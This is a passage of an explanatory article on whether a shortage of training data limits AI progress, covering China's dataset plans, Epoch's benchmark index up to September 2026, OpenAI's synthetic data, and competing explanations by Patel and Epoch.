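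China's plan for national datasets by 2028 is closer to Patel's view, because it aims at validated data for particular industries. Stan quotes Yu Xiaohui, who heads a Chinese research institute, as saying that competition in AI also depends on "high-quality data supply systems". Officials consider such data valuable, but it isn't necessarily what limits Chinese developers most. US export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips, and a government can commission datasets much sooner than it can build a leading chip industry.

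### The record up to September 2026

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The best score kept rising by about 14 to 15 points a year into September 2026. Meanwhile, no developer disclosed a text dataset larger than the one Alibaba used for Qwen3 in April 2025. If developers had run out of knowledge to train on in 2024, as Musk said, and progress depended on new human text, the rise in the best score should have slowed by now.

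Scores rose steadily, so a lack of web text had not caused a general stall by that date. The number of distinct web tokens is also unlikely to determine the rate of progress by itself, though the leading laboratories may have enlarged their datasets without saying so. Data could still be scarce, since scores might have risen faster with more good text, and developers may have kept up the pace only by spending more on each gain.

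An OpenAI spokesperson told Nature in 2024 that the company used private data from partners, synthetic data and material from human trainers as well as public text. OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day, or 36 trillion a year, about as many as the largest training datasets of the time contained. The company hasn't said how much of this output it trains on.

Because computation, expert examples and generated data all increased together, the index can't distinguish Patel's explanation from Epoch's. Both predict rising benchmark scores, especially where developers can build training tasks that resemble the tests. Scores on tasks with no prepared training data would be more informative. They should fall well behind the benchmark scores if coverage is the constraint, but improve with scale even without such data if the constraint is computation.

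Patel counts software engineering among the jobs that regularly involve problems far from the training data, and he would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. But his main reason is that AI will complement their work, so a rise in demand would be only weak evidence that training data coverage is the binding constraint.
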